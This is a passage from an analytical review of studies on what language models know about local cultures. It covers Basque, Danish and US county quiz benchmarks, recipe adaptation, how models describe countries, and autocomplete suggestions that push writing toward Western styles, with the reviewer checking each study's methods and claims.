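| **Few patterns** | House numbers | Religion, with separate blocs |
| **Many patterns** | Food, with shared staples and local differences | Currency |

All eight models grouped food with currency, as if each country had a cuisine unique to it. The researchers conclude that models learn national dishes as separate labels and miss the ingredients and cooking styles that neighbouring countries share. Li and colleagues' method had a similar problem with biryani.

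Larger models were not reliably better. Meta's Llama did better with 8 billion parameters than with 70 billion, and Google's Gemma did about equally well with 2 billion and 9 billion. The study did not include large commercial models, so it is unclear whether they make the same mistake.

For comparison, 80 people from 16 world regions ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to differ between countries. They, too, placed national dishes and currency near the country-specific end. They were not asked which countries resemble one another, so the ranking is weak evidence that people see regional clusters in food that the models miss.

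In a second experiment, six models recommended recipes to a simulated user over 1,200 conversations. The Llama models, which had done well on the first test, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes, according to an automated judge. Seven volunteers ranked a sample of the conversations similarly but found the recipes repetitive.

### What a low score says about web popularity

Myung and colleagues conclude that models do better on cultures with more coverage online. This is plausible, but they did not measure that coverage. They classified languages by how much data is available in them, which is a poor guide to how often documents mention qollo or Ethiopian street food. Chiu and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the high scores on South Asia: its presence in web text, and the many people in India whom AI companies hire to help with post-training. We cannot tell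 from the scores which matters more.

The number of accepted answers may also affect BLEnD's results. On average, annotators gave 4.38 different answers per question for the United States and 2.55 for Ethiopia, so a model had more ways to be right about the United States. This does not explain the whole ranking, since South Korea had a high score with only 2.83 answers per question and Assam had a low one with 4.65.

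Every question in BLEnD names the place, so a default gap is unlikely to explain a wrong answer. The cause could be a learning gap, a language gap, a documentation gap or a scoring error. To test the effect of popularity, researchers could compare document counts with accuracy, as Kandpal and colleagues did, but use only questions about Ethiopia asked in one language. This would remove many of the differences that make comparisons between countries hard to interpret.

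### The objection that these tests measure trivia

In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi and colleagues object that benchmarks often reduce culture to fixed facts and treat each country as a single culture. Anthropologists generally study culture as something people practise, which changes over time and with the situation. A model might know that Ethiopians like chips but still suggest a meat dish to a fasting Orthodox Christian. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend using realistic scenarios and having communities help design and check the tests.

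Ousidhoum and colleagues accept that their definition of culture is narrower than an anthropologist's. They defend using national borders and fixed topics because it makes collecting answers in many places feasible, and they call the dataset a starting point. BLEnD's questions about habits are closer to daily life than questions about capitals or monuments. A model that confuses North Korean habits with South Korean ones has a real problem, even if a correct answer would not prove that it understands either culture.

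The objection applies more strongly to multiple choice, where one answer has to represent a whole country. On average, only 3.16 of the five annotators agreed on the most common answer, and in Northern Nigeria the average was 2.78. In Britain, kebabs, burgers, and fish and chips each got two votes as a popular street food. The short-answer test accepts all three, but each multiple-choice question accepts only one.

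Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) tested whether models reflect this kind of disagreement by applying cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, to the World Values Survey in ten countries. The models often misjudged how far people within a country agree, either finding no consensus or exaggerating it. BLEnD records how many annotators gave each answer, but five people are too few to measure disagreement across a country, especially when some of them come from the same town.

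## Basque, Danish and US county questions: local gaps inside wealthy countries

A single score for a country also hides differences between its regions. When a model does badly on questions about a place like Ethiopia, the cause is hard to isolate because Ethiopia differs from the United States in wealth, language and internet access. Questions about obscure things in rich places with good internet access remove some of these differences. Four benchmarks include such questions, about the Basque Country, American counties, Danish works of art and the subjects of an online quiz site.

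### BertaQA: one quiz with a local and a global half

The Basque Country lies on both sides of the border between Spain and France. The Spanish part is one of Spain's richest regions, but few people speak Basque, which is unrelated to the neighbouring languages. *BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,756 trivia questions in Basque, collected from public sources that are no longer available. About half (2,364) cover local topics, such as where the Basque pelota champion Julian Retegi was born. The other 2,392 cover global topics, such as who wrote the music for the James Bond films. Each question has three answer options.

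Professional translators then produced an English version, leaving out questions that depended on knowing Basque. Both halves cover the same eight subjects and three difficulty levels, so the global half is a control for a model's general quiz ability.

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo answered 92% of the global questions correctly in English but only 72% of the local ones. The average gap across all the models was 27 points. GPT-4 Turbo's gap was widest in music and dance, where it got 90% of the global questions right and 53% of the local ones. Several of those local questions are about which town or valley a dance comes from. Its gap was narrowest in society and traditions, at 92% and 83%, but that category also includes questions about government institutions.

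Etxaniz and colleagues searched the web for the answers to 50 local questions that the best models had got wrong. They report finding 24 answers easily and 20 with difficulty, and failing to find 16. These add up to 60, so at least one count is wrong. Some of the missing answers may not be online, which would be a documentation gap. Others had changed over time. One of the 50 questions asks how many species of echidna there are, so the local half also contains some noise.

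### What Basque text adds

Etxaniz and colleagues also tested Latxa, a set of models made by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Basque text, much of it news. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the extra training raised the English score on local questions from 49% to 63% and lowered the score on global questions from 78% to 74%. Facts the model learned from Basque text therefore carried over to English, though not completely, since it scored 65% on the local questions in Basque.

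When software translated the Basque questions into English, the same model scored 46% on the local ones, 16 points lower than with the professional translation. The software may have garbled the names of local people and places.

Later scores come from *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), in which Sainz, Perez and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 on 4.3 million Basque documents. They estimate that Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, contains about 1,000 times as much English as Basque. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

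| Model | Local, in Basque | Global, in Basque | Local, in English | Global, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 67.1 | 50.5 | 77.5 |
| With Basque instructions only | 43.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 75.4 |
| With Basque documents only | 66.3 | 73.9 | 63.2 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5 | 83.5 | 57.0 | 85.5 |
| With Basque documents and English instructions | 77.7 | 87.4 | 74.7 | 88.5 |
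| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 91.0 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 93.5 | – | – |

The Basque documents raised the smaller model's score on local questions by 21 points in Basque and 13 in English. This time, its score on global questions hardly changed in English, but it rose by 7 points in Basque, so part of the larger local gain in Basque must come from a better command of the language.

A model trained only on the Basque instructions, which were machine-translated from English, got slightly worse at the local questions, so the local facts must have come from the documents. This fits the experiment by Sahu and colleagues, in which translated prompts added little knowledge of everyday life.

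After the full training, the 70-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o on local questions in Basque but still trailed it on global ones. The training narrowed the gap between the model's local and global scores from 30 points to 10. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the commercial models in the table, so current gaps may be smaller.

These results point to a learning gap, because the facts were available in Basque text.

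### LocalBench: English questions about American counties

The Basque questions combine an obscure subject with a small language. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) avoids the language problem with 14,782 English questions about 526 counties in the United States, one of the world's most heavily documented countries.

Official statistics, mostly from the census, supplied 6,120 of the questions, covering 34 indicators for each of 180 counties. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the rest, 4,662 from local news articles and 4,000 from local forums on Reddit. One news question is when a research programme began monitoring Sperry Glacier in Montana (2005). A second model filtered out unsuitable questions, and its decisions largely agreed with those of two people who checked 500 of them.

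Gao and colleagues divide local knowledge into three dimensions:

- **Physical** (4,237 questions): people's direct contact with a place, such as the share of residents who have lived in the same home for more than five years.
- **Cognitive** (7,029 questions): what people know about a place, including its history, culture and environment.
- **Relational** (3,516 questions): social ties and participation, such as the number of ballots cast in the 2020 election.

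The categories are broad. For example, the rate at which farmers fertilize cropland counts as cognitive, although few residents would know it. Much of the benchmark therefore tests knowledge of public records and local news rather than dishes or festivals.

The study counts 13 "models" because it tested 11 models and then tested two of them again with web search. For questions with a numerical answer, the researchers accepted anything within 2% of the correct figure. GPT-4o-mini marked the rest, and its marks matched those of human markers on 96% of a sample of 200. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for nine of the 13 set-ups.

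| Model | Non-numerical | Numerical |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6 | 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 27.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 27.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.9 | 3.1 |

Scores on the numerical questions are very low even though the government publishes these figures for every county in the sample, so putting a fact online is not enough for a model to learn it. But a figure such as a county's median household income is hard to remember to within 2%, and most residents would probably fail too.

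Alibaba's Qwen3 models did no better on non-numerical questions with 235 billion parameters than with 14 billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that the design of current models is poorly suited to local knowledge, but their results don't establish this, because the scores would also level off if the facts were missing from Qwen's training data.

LocalBench has no matching set of questions about nationally famous subjects, so it can't measure a local gap the way BertaQA does. The conference paper also gives no separate scores for rural and urban counties, which would have been a good test of the effect of documentation within one country.

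### Why search helped one model and hurt another

Search improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 4.3 points on non-numerical questions and did not improve it on numerical ones. Gao and colleagues report a larger gain of 13.6 points on the non-numerical questions, but that figure compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash without it.

GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern. Search more than doubled its score on numerical questions but lowered its score on the others by 11.4 points. Most of that drop came from wrong answers. With search, GPT-4.1 declined to answer about 7% of the non-numerical questions, whereas it answered them all without search. If it had answered those questions as accurately as it did without search, its score would have risen by only about 3 points.

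Gao and colleagues suggest that models differ in how well they filter out poor search results and combine the rest with what they already know. They also point out that search engines index local newsletters and forum threads incompletely. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from the scores without testing them.

The type of source may also matter. A census figure has an official page, while a search for a county news story from 2020 may return a newer story on the same subject with a different answer. This could explain GPT-4.1's results but not Gemini's. To test this, researchers would need to check whether each search returned a page containing the answer and whether the model used it.

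### Daisy: officially celebrated Danish culture

In 2006, Denmark's Ministry of Culture published the Danish Culture Canon, a list of 108 works that expert committees selected from architecture, visual art, design, film, literature, theatre and two kinds of music. In *Daisy*, Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) turned the canon into 741 questions in Danish.

The researchers gave the Wikipedia page for each work to Google's Gemma 3 27B, which wrote the questions and answers, and a native Danish speaker checked them. Some questions are about basic facts, such as who designed the Panton chair, and others are about details. As an example of a suitable question, the researchers gave Gemma one about the name of the small village near Glorup that has cottage-style houses (Svindinge).

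The models had to write short answers without seeing any options. The main score, F1, measures how many words a model's answer shares with the reference answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. The best of the five models, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 0.27. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.21, Gemma 0.19 and gpt-oss-20b 0.11.

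F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so an F1 of 0.27 does not mean that 27% of the answers were right. Suppose the reference answer is "Hans Christian Lumbye", the composer of a galop in the canon. A model that answers "Lumbye" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so it scores 0.5. A model that wrongly answers "Hans Christian Andersen" matches two of the three words and scores 0.67.

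Conflicting instructions about names may also have lowered the scores. Nielsen and colleagues told Gemma to write people's names in full, as in "Nikolaj Frederik Severin Grundtvig", but told the models taking the test to give names as Danish texts usually do. A model that followed its instructions and answered "N.F.S. Grundtvig" could therefore lose marks.

Even so, the sample answers include many real mistakes. Four of the five models correctly named the Panton chair's designer, but only Llama named Lumbye as the galop's composer. Gemma attributed the sculpture *Stående kvinde* ("Standing Woman") to Barbara Hepworth, a British sculptor far better known internationally than Astrid Noack, the Danish artist who made it. OLMo-7B made a similar mistake when it associated Japanese kimonos with people from other countries.

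### Documented, celebrated and still unknown

Nielsen and colleagues consider it very likely that all five models trained on Danish Wikipedia. If so, the low scores are evidence against the simple idea that a model knows whatever someone has written down. They are still consistent with the idea that a model's knowledge depends on how often a fact appears in its training data. Including a work in the canon doesn't produce thousands of web pages about the village near Glorup, and many of the details in Daisy may appear on only a few pages.

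Nielsen and colleagues similarly suggest that facts about Denmark are a weak signal in the training data as a whole. They also suggest that safety training may have made the models cautious. The sample answers don't support this, because most of the wrong ones are confident guesses.

Daisy can't show whether the models never learned these facts or learned them but failed to recall them. Asking the same questions as multiple choice would help separate the two, and asking them in English would test for a language gap. A matching set of questions about French or American works, for example, would show whether the models struggle with Danish culture in particular or with any questions this detailed. Larger commercial models might also do much better.

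### TriviaRoomQA: what larger models did and did not improve

BertaQA and Daisy each cover one small culture. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) covers a wider range of subjects in larger European languages. Its benchmark, TriviaRoomQA, has 8,640 French questions on 288 topics, taken from OpenQuizzDB, a site of quizzes written for people. Of these, 3,300 also exist in English, Italian, Spanish, German and Dutch. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

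The researchers tested 30 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On the French questions, the models averaged 69% on history and 63% on geography, but only 47% on food and 46% on music. French cheeses were among the six hardest topics, and fewer than ten models correctly answered more than half of the questions about Belgian beers. No model correctly named the label colour of Delirium Tremens, a Belgian beer.

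The results by continent suggest that models do better on famous topics from poorer countries than on obscure topics from rich ones. Models from North American developers averaged 61% on questions about Africa and 53% on questions about Europe. Models from European developers averaged 57% on Africa and 52% on Europe. Mosolova and Seddah attribute this partly to the choice of topics, since the African questions include ancient Egypt and famous cities, while the European ones include regional cheeses and forgotten comedians.

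Larger models generally scored higher, although Salamandra, a European model with 7 billion parameters, beat the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 in all six languages. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Llama 3.1's score from 49% to 66% in French and from 45% to 58% in Dutch, but the gap between its best and worst languages stayed at 8 points. Aya Expanse 32B, one of the strongest models, still scored 17 points lower on music than on history.

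On average, the models answered 52% of the questions correctly in at least one of the six languages but not in all of them. Mosolova and Seddah take this as a sign that access to knowledge depends on the language, but guessing could also produce a figure this high. The models averaged about 48% correct across the six languages, a score a model could reach by knowing 30% of the answers in every language and guessing the rest at random. It would then be inconsistent on about 57% of the questions, even though it knew the same answers in every language.

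The scoring method may make the gap between subjects look larger than it is. Software calculated how probable each option was as a continuation of the question and took the most probable one as the model's answer, rather than asking the model to choose from a list. The name of a rare cheese is improbable in almost any context, so a famous cheese might score higher even if the model had some knowledge of the right one.

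In a small comparison, five French speakers did better than the models on the six hardest topics. Their scores fell gradually as the questions got harder, while the models were close to chance even on the beginners' questions. In another small test, access to a search engine raised Qwen 3.5 9B's score from 47% to 79% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 51% to 63%. This suggests that the answers to many of these questions are online and fairly easy to find, unlike much of the material in LocalBench, although the searches may have found some of the quizzes themselves, which are also online.

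### Did the studies measure popularity?

None of the four studies tested whether questions about less popular things were harder. Etxaniz and colleagues assumed that Basque subjects are less prominent on the web than global ones. Gao and colleagues grouped counties as urban, suburban or rural but did not measure how much text exists about each. Nielsen and colleagues presumed that the models had seen the relevant Wikipedia pages, without counting how often the facts appear elsewhere.

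Mosolova and Seddah came closest to measuring popularity directly. They counted how often keywords for each topic occur in the training data of Ai2's Olmo 3 and found that 21% of the topics appear fewer than 100,000 times. They used the counts only to show that some topics are relatively rare, and did not compare the counts with accuracy. A topic's count is also a poor measure of how often a particular fact appears, since text that mentions French cheeses thousands of times may hardly ever mention how one of them is made.

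The Basque training experiments did not measure popularity, but they provide the strongest causal evidence because the researchers changed the models' training data and the local scores rose. The researchers added millions of documents at once, so the results don't show how many mentions a model needs to learn a particular fact. The Basque documents are public, so researchers could count how many contain both the subject and the answer of each local question. If frequency explains the gains, the adapted models should have improved most on the questions with the most such documents.

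## Recipes, cultural descriptions and writing suggestions: what reaches users

The Basque and Danish quiz questions had right answers, but many everyday requests do not. When someone asks for a recipe, a description of a country or help finishing a sentence, whatever the model includes becomes part of what that person cooks, reads or sends.

### Adapting a recipe

*Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi, 2026) compares how people and models adapt a dish to another country's cooking. The human recipes come from GlobalFusion, a collection covering 500 dishes. Each dish has reference recipes from its home country and versions from other countries. Moroccan couscous, for example, has a Jamaican version and a Mongolian one. Eight open models wrote about 1.3 million recipes for the same dishes and countries. Many prompts included a word such as "creative", "surprising",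 "authentic" or "traditional".

To measure how far a new version departs from the original, the researchers compared the words in the cooking instructions. Their main tool was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

*D*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*(*w*) log₂ [*P*(*w*) / *M*(*w*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ [*Q*(*w*) / *M*(*w*)]

Here *P*(*w*) is the word *w*'s share of the reference text, *Q*(*w*) is its share of the new recipe, and *M*(*w*) is the average of the two. The result is 0 when both texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 1 when they have no words in common.

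In an invented example, each recipe has only four words. The Moroccan reference has couscous, chickpeas, carrots and cumin. A human cook's Jamaican version replaces cumin with allspice. A model's version has couscous, allspice, thyme and chilli. Words that appear equally often in both texts add nothing to the divergence, and each word that appears in only one of them adds 1/8. The human version scores 2/8, or 0.25, and the model's scores 6/8, or 0.75.

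Carichon and colleagues call this score "uniqueness". They also used four related measures:

- **Difference** is the share of individual reference recipes that are further from the new recipe than a threshold, which reflects how much the references usually differ from one another.
- **Newness** counts words that appear or disappear, giving four times as much weight to those that appear.
- **New surprise** counts new combinations of words. In the example, three of the six possible pairs in the human version are new (those with allspice), while all six in the model's version are.
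- **Divergent surprise** looks at the words both texts share and measures how much the words around them have changed.

In the human recipes, these scores tended to rise with the distance between the two countries in values, language, religion and geography. The link was strongest for difference and new surprise. In the models' recipes, new surprise tended to fall with distance, and difference either fell or barely changed. Only newness followed the human pattern, and it was the weakest indicator of distance in the human recipes. Larger, newer and more multilingual models did no better.

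The measures may account for some of this result. Most of the models had difference scores above 0.9, and two Qwen models reached 0.998, so close to the maximum that the scores could hardly rise further for a more distant country. The models also diverged more than people did when writing a recipe for the dish's home country, which suggests that ordinary wording affects the scores. If a model writes "sauté until fragrant" where home cooks write "fry", the recipe counts as more novel even though the food is the same.

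The researchers also strongly penalized repeated words, although recipe instructions have to repeat ingredient names. The penalty may be why some models properly used fewer than 20% of the ingredients they listed in their adapted recipes. It could also have raised the models' novelty scores by pushing them towards unusual words.

### What happened to the ingredients

Across the whole collection, the ingredients in human versions stayed closest to the dish's home cuisine, while those in the models' versions moved towards the cuisine named in the prompt. In the study's couscous example, the human Jamaican versions combine Moroccan and Jamaican ingredients. The model's version has few Moroccan ingredients and relies mostly on Jamaican ones, of the kind found in jerk chicken.

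The couscous example may be extreme. The six models that followed instructions well kept 67–87% of the original ingredients, depending on the region, while people kept almost all of them. Carichon and colleagues conclude that less represented regions lose the most, but their figures only partly support this. The models kept the smallest share for the Middle East (67–72%) and South America (72–75%), but they kept more for the Caribbean (83–87%) than for Europe (78–80%), and about as much for Africa as for Europe.

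The models also gave the wrong country of origin in recipe titles 25–50% of the time when the prompt named no country, and 15–40% of the time when it named one. The errors favoured well-known cuisines, with China replacing Taiwan or Japan, and Morocco replacing Tunisia. Some of the dishes may belong to more than one country, as biryani does, and as couscous does in North Africa.

Carichon and colleagues offer two main explanations. One is that models treat novelty as adding unusual words, which loses the subtler signs of a cuisine. Asking for a "creative" recipe instead of a "traditional" one made little difference, which supports this explanation. The other is that models lose cultural distinctions in their middle layers and only partly recover them at the end. The evidence for this comes from translating the internal representations at five layers into words. But the middle layers also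 lost these distinctions when processing human recipes, so the loss alone can't explain why the models' recipes differed from the human ones.

The study shows that models substitute more than human recipe writers do, but not whether the results are worse. Nobody cooked the recipes or asked Jamaican cooks to judge them, and a person who requests a Jamaican version of couscous may be happy with jerk seasoning.

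### What people say matters in their culture

Knowing what members of a culture consider important helps in judging whether a description of the whole culture is balanced. MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Authenticity*, used answers to an open-ended survey question about which artifacts, practices or other features of their culture people valued most. They covered nine of the survey's 13 countries. The four they left out include Cameroon and Nigeria, the only African countries in the survey.

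Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers into categories. The researchers checked 258 answers, using translation software for languages they did not know well, and judged 97% of the labels correct. The table gives the percentage of each country's labels in each of five categories.

| Country | Buildings and places | Customs | Food | Festivals and other events | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
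| Brazil | 31.7 | 18.3 | 10.8 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| France | 35.7 | 10.0 | 14.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Germany | 40.5 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| India | 48.4 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Indonesia | 48.1 | 21.3 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| Italy | 50.1 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Japan | 55.6 | 11.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Mexico | 53.0 | 16.6 | 11.3 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| South Korea | 44.0 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Average | 45.2 | 14.2 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

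Buildings and places came first in every country, usually by a wide margin, so the web's emphasis on monuments may match what people name when asked about their culture. The wording of the question probably contributed to this result, since "cultural artifacts" suggests museum objects and old buildings. The category is also broad enough to include the Italian answer "Colosseum, Vesuvius", which names a volcano as well as a building.

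### How the models' descriptions compared

The researchers then gave 85 prompts about each country to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They ran each prompt five times, producing 425 answers per country from each model. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to record which categories each answer mentioned, then turned the totals into shares comparable with the survey's.

All three models weighted the categories of culture too evenly. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues describe the answers as encyclopedic and compare them to a tourist's view of a country. They list food, the arts, and values and beliefs among the categories that the models weighted badly. The paper shows the models' shares only in charts, but we can roughly estimate the direction of the errors. If every answer mentioned all 11 categories, each would get about 9%. Compared with the survey, that would overstate clothing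 and festivals in all nine countries, understate food in Brazil, France, Italy and Mexico, and overstate food in the other five.

The scoring method makes such a mismatch hard to avoid. An answer gets one mark for mentioning buildings, whether in a single sentence or in ten paragraphs. Even if every answer mentioned buildings, they could reach a 45% share of the marks only if the average answer covered about 2.2 categories, and few long descriptions of a country are that narrow. About four-fifths of the prompts made requests such as "Tell me about Japan" without mentioning culture, so a broad answer was reasonable.

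The same problem affects the study's finding that the three models' errors correlated at about 0.97. The researchers attribute this correlation to a bias shared across training data. But if all three models give nearly equal weight to everything, subtracting the same survey results from each will produce nearly identical errors, whatever data the models learned from.

GPT-4o and Claude matched the survey less well for countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini showed no clear trend. Nine countries are too few to establish a general pattern, and a Gemini model labelled the answers of all three models, including Gemini's.

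### Would naming more artifacts be better?

Stepanyan and colleagues' audit credited a country whenever an answer included one of its artifacts. But an extra garment or festival could make a description less faithful by the survey's standard, because it takes space from things respondents said they valued more. A longer list also leaves out how a dish fits into a family meal or why a festival matters, which may be closer to what respondents meant by customs and values.

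But the survey is a poor guide to what users need from a model, because someone who names a temple as the most important part of their culture may still want a recipe. The categories also don't show which artifacts an answer included. Offering more artifacts would help most when a user wants a choice of dishes or festivals and the model keeps suggesting the same few. In a short description of a country, the balance between subjects matters more than the number of artifacts.

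### Writing suggestions for Indians and Americans

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested how a model's defaults affect people's writing when they appear as suggestions. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, each of whom had lived in only one country. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival or holiday, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

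The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with autocomplete. When they paused, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words, which they could accept. The model was not told where they lived. The first food it suggested to the Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Its suggestions adapted once people had typed something Indian, so the gap was in what it suggested by default.

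Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions on average, and Americans 19%. Accepted text made up 53% of the Indians' writing and 42% of the Americans'. With suggestions, the average task time fell from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans. The total time saved did not differ reliably between the groups. The larger gain for Americans reported in the study's summary is the gain per accepted suggestion.

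Suggestions also made the two groups' writing more alike. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same subject rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 indicates identical meaning. Texts within each country also became more similar. Suggestions moved Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to that of unaided Americans, and Americans' writing 0.12 closer to that of unaided Indians. Both shifts are small, and the statistical tests overstate their certainty because each text appears in dozens of the pairs compared.

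Another test used a program to predict each writer's country. It was right for 90.6% of the texts written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%, barely better than the 55% it would have achieved by always predicting "Indian". The emails contained few dishes or festivals, so the suggestions must have affected style as well as subject matter. The Indians' vocabulary also became as varied as the Americans', which did not change.

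### Did people choose different foods and festivals?

The evidence that suggestions changed people's choices is much weaker. None of the 24 Indians who wrote unaided chose sushi, while three of the 36 with suggestions did. If three of these 60 people were going to choose sushi anyway, all three would land in the group with suggestions by chance about one time in five. Christmas was about as common without suggestions (12.5%) as with them (13.9%).

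Agarwal and colleagues also report that a smaller share of Indians chose an Indian public figure with suggestions (44%, or 16 of 36) than without (54%, or 13 of 24). But their list of choices shows that 23 of the 36 participants with suggestions chose an Indian figure. They named 16 different figures, some more than once. The correct share is 64%, which is higher than in the group without suggestions.

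Descriptions of Indian artifacts may have become blander when people used writing suggestions. Writing about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, one unaided writer mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and four days of sweets and firecrackers. One who used suggestions referred to family gatherings and a time of "happiness and warmth". An unaided writer described Malabar-style biryani with nutmeg and date chutney, while another, using suggestions, praised biryani for its "rich flavors and spices".

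These are selected examples, written by different people. The Diwali text written with suggestions also describes painting the house and lighting lamps, and the biryani text mentions the Hyderabadi style. For Ugadi, a new year festival in southern India, the text written with suggestions describes the ritual meal in more detail than the one written without them. To show that suggestions reduce detail, researchers would need to count the specific details in every text without knowing which were written with suggestions.

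### The effect can run in either direction

A later experiment suggests that people adopt the style of a draft, whichever culture it resembles. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American workers to write three emails to a supervisor in their own language. The workers wrote the first email alone and the other two with a ready-made draft, one direct and one full of apologies and polite hedging.

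Without a draft to work from, the Japanese emails were more apologetic and indirect than the American ones. When given a draft, people in both countries moved towards its style. Direct drafts changed the Japanese emails most, and indirect drafts changed the American ones most. This is partly expected, because a writer who already apologises a lot has little to change to match an apologetic draft. Sakai and colleagues also picked the drafts that contrasted most in style, so everyday tools would probably have smaller effects. Models wrote more indirect drafts from Japanese prompts than from English ones, so someone working in Japanese may get a more suitable draft by default.

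### From model output to training data

Agarwal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which people accept biased suggestions and publish the results, and later models learn from that text and make even more biased suggestions. They did not test whether this happens. Other research supports parts of the loop, mostly for small languages, where a modest amount of machine-written text can make up much of what is online.

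There is good evidence that machine-written text accumulates on small Wikipedias. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40–60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). The magazine estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences in the Inuktitut edition, written in an Inuit language of Canada, contained machine-made passages.

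An audit in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) flagged 44 of 106 Swahili Wikipedia articles (42%) as created by bots or with the site's translation tool, compared with 13.3% of all the articles it checked. People can correct the tool's drafts before publishing them, so a flagged article isn't necessarily a bad one. The audit also tested whether flagged articles make language editions more alike. Removing them barely changed the study's measure of how differently the editions describe religion, from 0.034 to 0.032. This is some evidence against a strong effect, although the audit covered only a sample of articles in most languages.

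Machine-made text also reaches training data. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, the web crawl that Naous and Xu used to count Arabic names. Only 42.2% of the pages came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% appeared to be machine translations, and 21.9% were Hebrew pages that software had mistaken for Yiddish. Since mC4 is older than ChatGPT, the problem began with earlier translation software.

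Katz and colleagues built a cleaner collection of Yiddish text, mostly from 12,000 digitised books, and trained Llama 3.1 8B further on it. The new model beat general-purpose models of similar size on Yiddish tasks and wrote more natural Yiddish, with fewer German-sounding forms. This shows that good text helps, but the general-purpose models had not received the same amount of extra Yiddish, so the comparison cannot show how much damage machine-translated pages do.

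Model-written text can also be useful training material. *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to generate training examples for translation systems in languages with little text. About 9,000 Georgian lines were unrelated to the source text and contained something like a statement about GPT-4o's training date. The researchers filtered these out. Plausible mistakes, such as the wrong ingredient in a festival dish, would be much harder to filter out.

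The loop's effects could also go unnoticed, because some tests use text from Wikipedia. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) replaced the human translations in a test for translation software with versions by GPT-4o-mini. Most systems then scored higher, and their ranking could change. Software can therefore appear to improve because the test has become more like machine output.

No published study seems to have followed the whole loop for cultural artifacts, from a suggestion to a web page and then to a later model that knows less about a dish or mentions it less often. Editors and developers can also interrupt this loop. When Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia, he deleted almost everything in it. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors restricted translators paid by the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit,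 after finding swapped sources and unsupported sentences. A translator who receives four warnings within six months now loses the right to edit after another such error. The association told 404 Media that it was adding a check by a second model alongside human review. Small editions with few active volunteers can do less of this checking.

### Is the skew a harm?

The most direct harm is poor service. Labeling a Tunisian recipe Moroccan is a mistake, and an Indian writer who has to reject pizza and Christmas before getting a useful suggestion has a worse tool than an American does. Users of built-in autocomplete often can't tell the model where they live, so they can't fix this with a better prompt. Convergence in writing style has also been measured, but people may disagree about whether it is harmful, since someone writing in a second language may welcome an email that sounds more American.

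There is much less evidence for larger fears. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that constant Western suggestions could lead people to see their own culture as inferior or lose touch with it. Others might worry that restaurants and weavers will lose trade if assistants never mention their food or cloth. The experiments lasted minutes and did not measure what people later cooked, celebrated or bought. Testing for lost trade would require sales figures from before and after people in an area began using assistants, along with figures from a similar area for comparison.

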